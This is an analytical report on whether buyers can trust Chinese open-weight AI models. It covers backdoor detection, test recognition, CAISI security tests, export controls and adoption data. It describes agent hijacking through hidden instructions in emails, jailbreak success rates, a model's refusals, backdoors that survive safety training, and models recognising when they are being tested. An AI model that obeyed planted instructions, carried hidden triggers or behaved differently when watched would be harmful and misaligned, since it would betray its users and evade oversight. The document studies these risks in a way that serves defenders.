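A programmer can inspect an antivirus program for a line of code that sends files to Moscow, but a model's weights contain no such line. The model turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next token. Billions of weights contribute to every answer, and the same weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects, so even the developer can't read them like code.

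Buyers therefore learn about a model mostly by running it, but a test that finds no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. If a company sends a model 10,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident, by a standard rule of thumb, that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 80,000 exchanges a day, that still allows up to 24 failures daily.

The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, but someone planting a backdoor would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 32,000 years.

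A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour, but it makes good conduct in the test weaker evidence of good conduct in real use.

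In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China warned in a joint report that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). This is also true of American models, but it matters more for Chinese ones because buyers are suspicious of their developers.

### What the US government's tests found

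Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The table gives the capability results from five of its reports, the last written with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Chinese model | Report | Main American comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1 |
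| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Solved 56.2% of a set of real software problems; GPT-5 solved 63.0% and Opus 4 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The best American models at hacking | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; the American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11 |

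A buyer worried about hidden behaviour learns more from the security tests. In the first report, CAISI examined agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

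Hijacking is the more serious problem for buyers because it turns their own agents against them. But the attacker can be anyone who can send an email, and needs no help from DeepSeek or Beijing.

GLM-5.2 did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the agency downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When it used software to search for attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to develop an exploit when working as an agent, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

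CAISI has also tested models for political slant. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, and the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and it was barely censored in Spanish or Arabic.

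CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for censorship. The joint assessment of K3 covered only hacking, so it is of little help to a company that wants to use K3 for customer service.

### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

An American agency is awkwardly placed to grade Chinese models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which put Z.ai on the Entity List, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and look for malign foreign influence. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

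Some of the bias may lie in the choice of questions. A test of agreement with Chinese talking points cannot detect a model that repeats an American official line. The security tests in the GLM-5.2 report also ran the closed American models with their developers' additional filters switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI's reason was that a company hosting the weights itself would get them without filters. That is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between two products, but it doesn't compare the models alone, and a company could add its own filters.

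Other results did not help CAISI promote American AI. In 2025 it found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average, but seven months later CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The agency had committed to its benchmarks in advance. It found V4 Pro about as good as an eight-month-old American model, whereas DeepSeek's own results put it level with models two months old.

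Others have reached similar conclusions about capability. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3, a Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 and completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

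These checks don't cover hijacking or censorship, the findings that matter most for trust. Anyone can download the weights and run such tests, but CAISI's hijacking benchmark is private, so an outsider would have to build a new one. The evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from a source even less neutral than CAISI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on the website of Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

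### R1's code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested for a subtler fault by checking whether politically sensitive terms in a prompt made the model's code less secure. The researchers ran the published R1 weights themselves, so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. They combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of a background instruction. One version told the model that it was writing code for an industrial control system in Tibet, and others mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. Each model in the study answered every prompt five times, giving 30,250 answers per model, and a second AI model scored the code for security. On 85 answers that a person had also scored,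 the AI judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt gave no political or other background detail, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for a control system in Tibet. Asked separately for a website for Uyghurs, R1 built an app with no working login, so anyone could open its administration page. The site it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

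The Tibet figure calls for some caution. Each background version had 250 answers, so if the true rate were 19%, the measured rate would typically vary by about 2.5 percentage points by chance. Among 121 versions, about three should come out at least five points too high even if the model had no bias. An excess of eight points is more than chance would normally produce, but the stronger evidence of bias is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure.

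R1 also refused 45% of the requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always carried them out. In its reasoning, R1 noted that the group was sensitive, decided to focus on the technical side, and wrote a detailed plan, but it then answered that it could not help. Since CrowdStrike had bypassed DeepSeek's servers, the refusal must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike found the same effects, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Using an American base model therefore does not rule them out, and a company that trains its own model on the output of Chinese models could import a bias it has not thought to test for.

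### Censorship, carelessness and sabotage

These findings could have three different causes. The developer may have trained the model to avoid certain subjects, neglected its security, or deliberately made it harmful to particular users. A company deciding whether to use R1 for accounting software should care a great deal about deliberate harm but very little about which subjects the model avoids.

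The evidence for censorship is strong. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", which gives developers a legal reason to train models to censor. Kimi K2 Thinking is heavily slanted in Chinese but only lightly in English, which suggests that the aim was to satisfy regulators at home. A campaign to influence Americans would presumably have slanted the English answers more.

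Carelessness is the best explanation for the jailbreaks and hijackings. DeepSeek spent less effort than its American rivals on making its models resist attacks, or had less success at it. GLM-5.2's record shows that a Chinese developer can do better.

The insecure code is harder to classify. CrowdStrike said it could not determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write bad code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. If censorship training taught R1 to associate "Uyghurs" with something negative, that association might also have worsened the code it wrote for them.

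The flaws also don't look like sabotage. In one example, R1 wrote passwords directly into the program and produced code that would not run. A saboteur would want working code with a hole that only the saboteur knew about. Crude mistakes could still be a cover for sabotage, and no test of the finished model can rule that out. At the end of 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified backdoor in an advanced model. But the buyer in the worked example, who would give up the open model once its expected loss from hidden behaviour passed 35, still has no measured probability for calculating that loss.

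### Looking for planted behaviour

Researchers study planted behaviour mostly by planting it themselves and checking whether a method can find it. Planting it is not difficult. *SilentCall* (2026) needed only ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, to make open-weight agents secretly misuse the tools they control. It also provides four ways to detect the behaviour.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to find backdoors without running the suspect model. A program compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and makes a one-page list of the words that the changes affect most. An AI model then reads the list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 models with backdoors and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models.

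Those are good results, but the method would raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose one in a thousand fine-tuned models on a download site has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, the method would catch about 85 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly flag about 2,200 clean ones, so only around 4% of its alarms would be real. It found none of the backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-on files that many people use to customise a model. A short program with fixed rules did about as well from the same page, and the AI model found more backdoors when it could also read the output of a check that ran the suspect model and needed little compute.

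Bulut's method also needs a trusted earlier version of the model, which the buyer of a Chinese flagship lacks. It could reveal what someone did to Qwen after Alibaba published it, but not what Alibaba did while training it. DeepSeek published V3, the model underneath R1, but a buyer who suspects R1 has good reason to suspect V3 too.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found traces of the trigger in the fine-tuned weights. In all 14 ordinary cases, the method's top candidate from the model's entire vocabulary was one of the trigger's tokens. The method still succeeded in 10 of 12 cases when the attacker disguised the backdoor by retraining the early part of the network on clean data. In eight models that the attacker trained with a penalty, the trigger was no longer the top candidate overall, although it still came first at some point in the network. The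 models tested had only around 350 million parameters. Kimi K3 has about 8,000 times as many, and the experiments do not show that the method works at that size.

### Retraining a model someone else trained

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Training adjusts the weights wherever the model's answers differ from the desired ones, but if no training example contains the trigger, the model never misbehaves during training and the backdoor goes uncorrected. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more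 precisely.

Censorship is easier to address by retraining, because the person retraining the model knows which questions to ask. Perplexity tried this with R1 1776, a version of R1 it published in February 2025. Lambert's newsletter cites results from SpeechMap, a public project that records which sensitive questions models refuse. Perplexity's and Microsoft's retrained versions were only slightly more willing than the original R1 to discuss American politics, and Microsoft's refused outright more often than any other model built on DeepSeek's V3. Lambert thought the retrained models did better on subjects that are sensitive in China but often worse on others that mattered more to Western users.

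Even so, he found that companies often treated these versions as "good enough". Whatever the retraining changed, an American name on the model may have helped them persuade colleagues who objected to a Chinese one. The retraining could hardly have been meant to fix the insecure code for Tibet, since CrowdStrike reported that problem nine months after R1 1776 came out.

People with bad intentions can also retrain a model to remove its refusals, which the House committees say would take a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3. A company's practical protection may depend more on what it lets the model do. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. A company can check those settings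 itself, unlike the developer's intentions.

### Does it matter that users know the model is Chinese?

Some political slant in a Chinese model would matter less if people discounted what it told them. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested this on 403 American adults in April 2026. Each person debated a chatbot for three rounds about government surveillance or the effects of social media. The researchers introduced the chatbot as either DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. In both cases it was OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the person believed.

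People changed their minds substantially, and labeling the chatbot as Chinese made no detectable difference to how much. They argued back just as much and conceded points just as readily. Before the conversation, they had rated the chatbot labeled Chinese lower on human-like trust, which covers honesty and good intentions, but not on its ability to do the job.

A company that deploys a slanted model can't count on a label to protect its users, and many users won't see one anyway, as Cursor's customers discovered.

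The experiment is a poor guide to purchasing, however. The participants did not choose their chatbot, gave it no confidential files, and would not have to answer to a customer or a regulator if something went wrong. The company they were shown was fictional and had no history, while a purchasing manager considering DeepSeek has read about the bans. A buyer decides before using the model for real work, when it has little to go on except its opinion of the developer, and that opinion was the only thing the Chinese label reliably changed in the experiment.

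Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, asked 405 Chinese users of both domestic and foreign AI products how they felt about DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Those with more trust in China's institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably. The sample leaned towards young students, and the survey cannot establish cause. But if foreign buyers also judge a model partly by the government behind it, a clean security report will persuade fewer of them than the quality of the testing warrants.

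## The Fable 5 suspension and Beijing's review: governments that can cut off access

Publishing a model's weights does little to settle doubts about hidden behaviour, but it does more to reassure buyers who fear losing access. In the summer of 2026, two governments gave those buyers reason to worry. The US government cut customers off from an American closed model for 18 days. A week after that suspension ended, Reuters reported that officials in Beijing were discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models, including open ones.

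### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

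Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the two legal bases that Commerce cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The order went much further than the regulation, since Anthropic needed a licence even to serve a Canadian accountant. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military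 intelligence* (2026), an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the Act's provision before.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who sends Fable a prompt never receives its weights or code. Commerce had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules let companies give foreigners in the United States finished software even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) judged the legal authority plausible but shared the doubt about remote use,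 noting that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring such access under export law. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

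Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several older Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, a Chinese model could supply anything the order kept from a foreign attacker. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether other models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones, remained unrestricted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

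### What customers could do

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), another law firm's guide, advised companies to find every tool that called the two models, including through an alias or automatic upgrade. The companies could then send the work to Claude Opus 4.8 or another supplier's model, after checking that their contracts and data rules allowed the substitute.

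The suspension was probably only an inconvenience for most customers, because Fable had been on sale for three days and few companies can have built much on it. Losing Opus 4.8 as well would have hurt far more, and nothing in the order explained why Commerce could not do the same to that model.

American organisations got access back first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Customers therefore got back a slightly different product, whereas a developer can't change a copy that someone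 has already downloaded.

In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he gave no criteria for deciding this. Spencer Fane recommends that customers negotiate contracts that cover government cut-offs and give them notice, help moving to another model, and a right to leave. A customer compensated under such a contract would still lose access to the model. Other American suppliers were exposed too; DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

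In the first section's worked example, the trusted closed API had a total expected loss of 5. Suppose the order persuades a foreign buyer that an American model is as likely to disappear as a Chinese one, and this adds 20 to that loss. The closed API's net value to the buyer falls from 45 to 25. The buyer will then accept an expected loss from hidden behaviour of up to 55, instead of 35, before giving up the distrusted developer's open model, even though its opinion of the Chinese developer has not improved.

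### Z.ai's offer of a model nobody could withdraw

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order. Subscribers could use the model immediately, and the company promised to publish the weights under the MIT licence later that week. It wrote on social media that frontier intelligence should not "be subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

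That fairly describes a downloaded copy, but not the service Z.ai was selling that weekend. Its subscribers depend on the company and the Chinese government, much as Fable customers depended on Anthropic and the US government.

On the Monday, Z.ai's shares rose by as much as 48% and closed 32.8% higher, according to Chang. This was the first day of trading since both the order and the announcement of GLM-5.2, so the rise does not by itself show that investors expected the order to drive customers away from American models. Z.ai's shares fell after the launch of Kimi K3, which shows that a strong new model can move them without US government action. The rise also came before anyone could download GLM-5.2's weights.

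Chinese models were already popular before the order. Gordon notes that the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the previous week came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Quartz (2026) reports that American companies on the platform had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February. An OpenRouter analyst pointed to price, saying the open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American models.

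### Looking for customers who switched

The most detailed figures come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that used OpenRouter's data to measure each developer's share of the text users sent to models in June.

| Developer or model | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (Fable released, then withdrawn) | 16–22 June (GLM-5.2 arrives) | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
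| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

The post concludes that GLM took the share that Anthropic lost, but its figures are at least as consistent with GLM-5.2 having taken most of its users from the four other Chinese developers. From the second week to the fourth, Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, while those four together lost 8.5. With GLM-5.2 included, the Chinese developers' combined share stayed at about two-thirds all month.

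Anthropic's loss also looks smaller compared with the week before Fable came out, when its share was 19.1%. Total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens that week to 32 trillion in the last week of June, so Anthropic handled about a fifth more text at the end of the month than at the start, even with Fable switched off.

The daily figures are more revealing. Z.ai already had a model on OpenRouter when the order came, GLM-5.1, which had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. Over the next three days it handled 42, 36 and 50 billion. Two of those days were a weekend, but the Monday was below average as well. Traffic to Z.ai's models jumped only on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 reached the platform. If developers had been rushing to Z.ai because of the order, some of them should have turned up earlier. (GLM-5.1 was a weaker model than Fable, so others may have been waiting for something better.)

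Spending data show no sudden change either. Nolan cites Ramp's figure that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI paid for a platform offering open and Chinese models in July. Ramp's figure was 4.5% in January and 5.8% in June (see the section on DeepSeek), so July continued a rise of about 0.3 percentage points a month. However, a large company may need more than a few weeks to change suppliers.

GLM-5.2 was nevertheless a hit. The number of customers using it on Vercel grew about eighty-fold in its first full week, according to Quartz. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that the ban on Anthropic's flagship was giving the model time to take business from the American laboratories. That is plausible, since GLM-5.2 had one fewer strong competitor during its launch. But a good, low-priced model would have attracted users that week anyway, and these figures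 can't show how many fewer it would have had if Fable had been on sale.

Fear of an American cut-off could benefit developers outside China. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that governments and companies would look at the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere as well as at Chinese open models. South Korea was already running a state-backed contest to build Korean-language models. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, although OpenAI is subject to the same export law as Anthropic.

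### Beijing considers limits of its own

On 7 July, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that the talks covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released. The officials also discussed tougher penalties for leaking or stealing AI technology. They had not settled on any measure or timetable.

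The meetings must have begun around the time of Z.ai's post about models that nobody should be able to withdraw. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington work with American developers to control the release of dangerous models and wanted a similar power.

Events over the next three weeks seemed to suggest the opposite. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Officials had until 27 July to stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights, and they let the release go ahead.

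### How two sets of analysts read Beijing

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, warns in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) against treating Xi's sentence as a decision. He notes that openness was the first of four points in the speech and that the second called for AI to be secure and controllable. The phrase about open source goes back to the 2017 AI plan, and Chinese leaders have long paired development with security. He thinks the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

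Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents using open models, because China's internet already has several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and the best models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen, would be more likely to push them towards control. Even then, they might require safeguards rather than forbid publication. He also notes that Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, so officials can expect any new danger to appear in the United States first. They would have less reason to expect this if the gap closed.

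Cheung and Wang (2026) see a clearer plan. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, they argue that open weights serve Beijing's idea of security. Chinese banks, ministries and military units can run a downloaded model offline, on classified data, without depending on a foreign provider that could cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to published models, which helps a country short of advanced American chips.

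On this account, Beijing will continue to allow open releases but sort models into tiers. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file a notice for basic open technology, frontier technology would be subject to security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive technology would in principle not be opened. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining this approach to the public.

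Chinese experts were already discussing tiers at the roundtable, before the Fable order. The case for controls therefore predates Washington's action, though that action may have strengthened it.

A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) argued against controls, telling Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little because hardly anyone has enough computing power to use them at a scale that threatens China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This argument underestimates the companies that host these models, because a criminal who could never afford to run Kimi K3 can rent access to it.

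### The rules in October and after

The evidence since August fits the tiers better than a general endorsement of openness, though it is also consistent with Webster's view that the balance was still unsettled. In October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), companies must register certain exports in advance while the ministries finish the list. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

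So far Beijing has not used the process to stop releases by the leading developers. On 22 October, the account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for publishing their models and licensing them abroad, and said companies could continue their commercial efforts "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Registration is a light burden, but it gives officials an opportunity to refuse permission.

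According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the proposal would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without restriction. Beijing wants oversight when a company transfers or licenses the technology itself, or deploys it on servers abroad.

The Chinese proposal suits wary foreign buyers badly, because it covers the downloads they rely on but not the service they refuse to use. In June, Washington cut off a service, but American export rules exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely.

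| | United States, June 2026 | China, proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government restricts | Use of two closed models by any foreign national | Transfer, licensing or overseas deployment of listed AI technology |
| Use through the developer's own service | Cut off for 18 days | Unaffected |
| Copies that buyers already hold | None existed | Beyond recall |
| Later versions | Commerce may impose the licence requirement again | Developers may need to register first, and officials could restrict the most sensitive |

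Developers have also begun to restrict releases themselves. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax removed some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model and will offer them only to a limited set of research institutions in China. In early December, DeepSeek set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma, who writes for the state-run Global Times, does not establish whether officials asked for these steps. Even so, MiniMax's arrangement looks a lot like the top tier in Chen's scheme.

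### A permanent copy and an uncertain successor

Nobody can recall weights that a buyer has downloaded, but nothing obliges a developer to publish the next version, or its government to allow it. How much this matters depends on how quickly a model becomes outdated and how much it costs to adopt.

Developers on OpenRouter switch models quickly, since they only have to change a line in a program. Three days after GLM-5.2 reached the platform, traffic to GLM-5.1 had collapsed, and it settled at about half its earlier level. A bank that has spent months testing a model will keep it longer, but it has also committed more on the expectation that later versions will follow.

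The buyer from the first section can serve as an example again, with invented numbers over three years. The open model on a domestic host leaves it 65 a year and the trusted closed API 45, an advantage of 20 for the open model. Adopting the open model costs 40 once, for testing and new software. If the developer publishes a new version every year, the buyer gains 60 over three years, or 20 after the cost of adoption. If the developer stops after the first version, the ageing copy might lose 15 in annual value each year after the first. The advantage would then be 20 in the first year and 5 in the second, and the buyer would go back to the closed API in the third, having gained 25 and spent 40. The buyer should therefore adopt the open model only if it puts the chance of further releases above 43%, even though nobody can take the first copy away.

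This is close to the problem Farrell and Gallini described, in which customers with high set-up costs hold back unless the seller commits in advance. Publishing a model commits the developer only for that model. A developer could sign a contract promising a host later versions, but an export ban would override it.

If Washington's Fable order leads the buyer to add 20 to the expected loss from the American API, the open Chinese model's advantage in the three years is 40, 25 and 10, even if no successor ever appears. That totals 75 against a cost of 40, so the buyer should now take the copy whatever Beijing decides.

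Buyers can reduce the remaining risk by using models from several developers, as long as some are outside China. A company that relies on DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi is protected if one of the three firms changes its mind, but a single decision by China's Ministry of Commerce could stop the next versions of all three.

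## How far Chinese open models have spread

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put open models at 4% of companies' spending on AI models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) put them at 78% of the text passing through its platform in the week of 23 November. Both figures include non-Chinese models. They can both be right because one measures spending and the other measures text, among different groups of customers.

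### What each measure counts

Download counts measure requests for a model's files, and many of these requests are automated. If a company's test system downloads a small Qwen model for each of its 200 daily runs, it adds about 6,000 downloads a month but no new users. Download counts also leave out people who use a model through a hosting company, and they favour small models, as with Sber's GigaChat.

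Derivative models show that somebody has worked with the weights, which takes more effort than downloading them. But one hobbyist can upload dozens of near-identical versions, while companies that build products on Chinese weights, as Cursor and Harvey did with Kimi, usually keep their versions private. The number of derivatives is therefore a better measure of enthusiasts' activity than of business use.

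Platforms that route requests to many models record which model handled each request and at what price, but they miss self-hosting and anything bought directly from a developer or a big cloud company. They also measure use in tokens, and agents use many more of these because they re-read their own work at every step. According to OpenRouter, the average agent request in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behave like people. In November, agents sent 79% of the tokens but made 21% of the requests. A model that is popular for low-priced agent work will therefore look much bigger by tokens than by the number of people who rely on it.

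Spending data have the opposite bias. A company that moves its work to a model costing a tenth as much appears to use a tenth as much AI, and one that runs the weights itself may not appear at all. Scientific papers do reveal self-hosted use and usually name the authors' institutions, but they come out months after the work and cover an unusual group of users.

### The "nearly 30%" in OpenRouter's study

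*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. It was written by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who could see each request's model, host, length and billing region, but not its text.

The study's best-known figure is that Chinese open models reached nearly 30% of all tokens in some weeks. This is easy to confuse with the study's estimate that open models from all countries together had settled at roughly 30%. Chinese open models averaged 13.0% over the year, up from a weekly low of 1.2% in late 2024. Open models from the rest of the world averaged 13.7%, and closed models from outside China averaged 70%. The study counts developers in Taiwan and Hong Kong as Chinese.

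Much of this use had little to do with business. Role-playing and interactive fiction made up more than half of the tokens that open models processed. For Chinese open models the share was about a third, while programming and technology together accounted for 39%. Usage stayed high after launch weeks, which Aubakirova and colleagues take as a sign of real production use. That is plausible, but people who write fiction with a chatbot can also keep using the same model.

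The study is still useful as a baseline, but it no longer describes current use. OpenRouter processed more tokens in each full week after 28 September 2026 than in the whole year the study covers. Open models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, yet closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. If that share was 74%, a token on a closed model cost on average about ten times as much as one on an open model.

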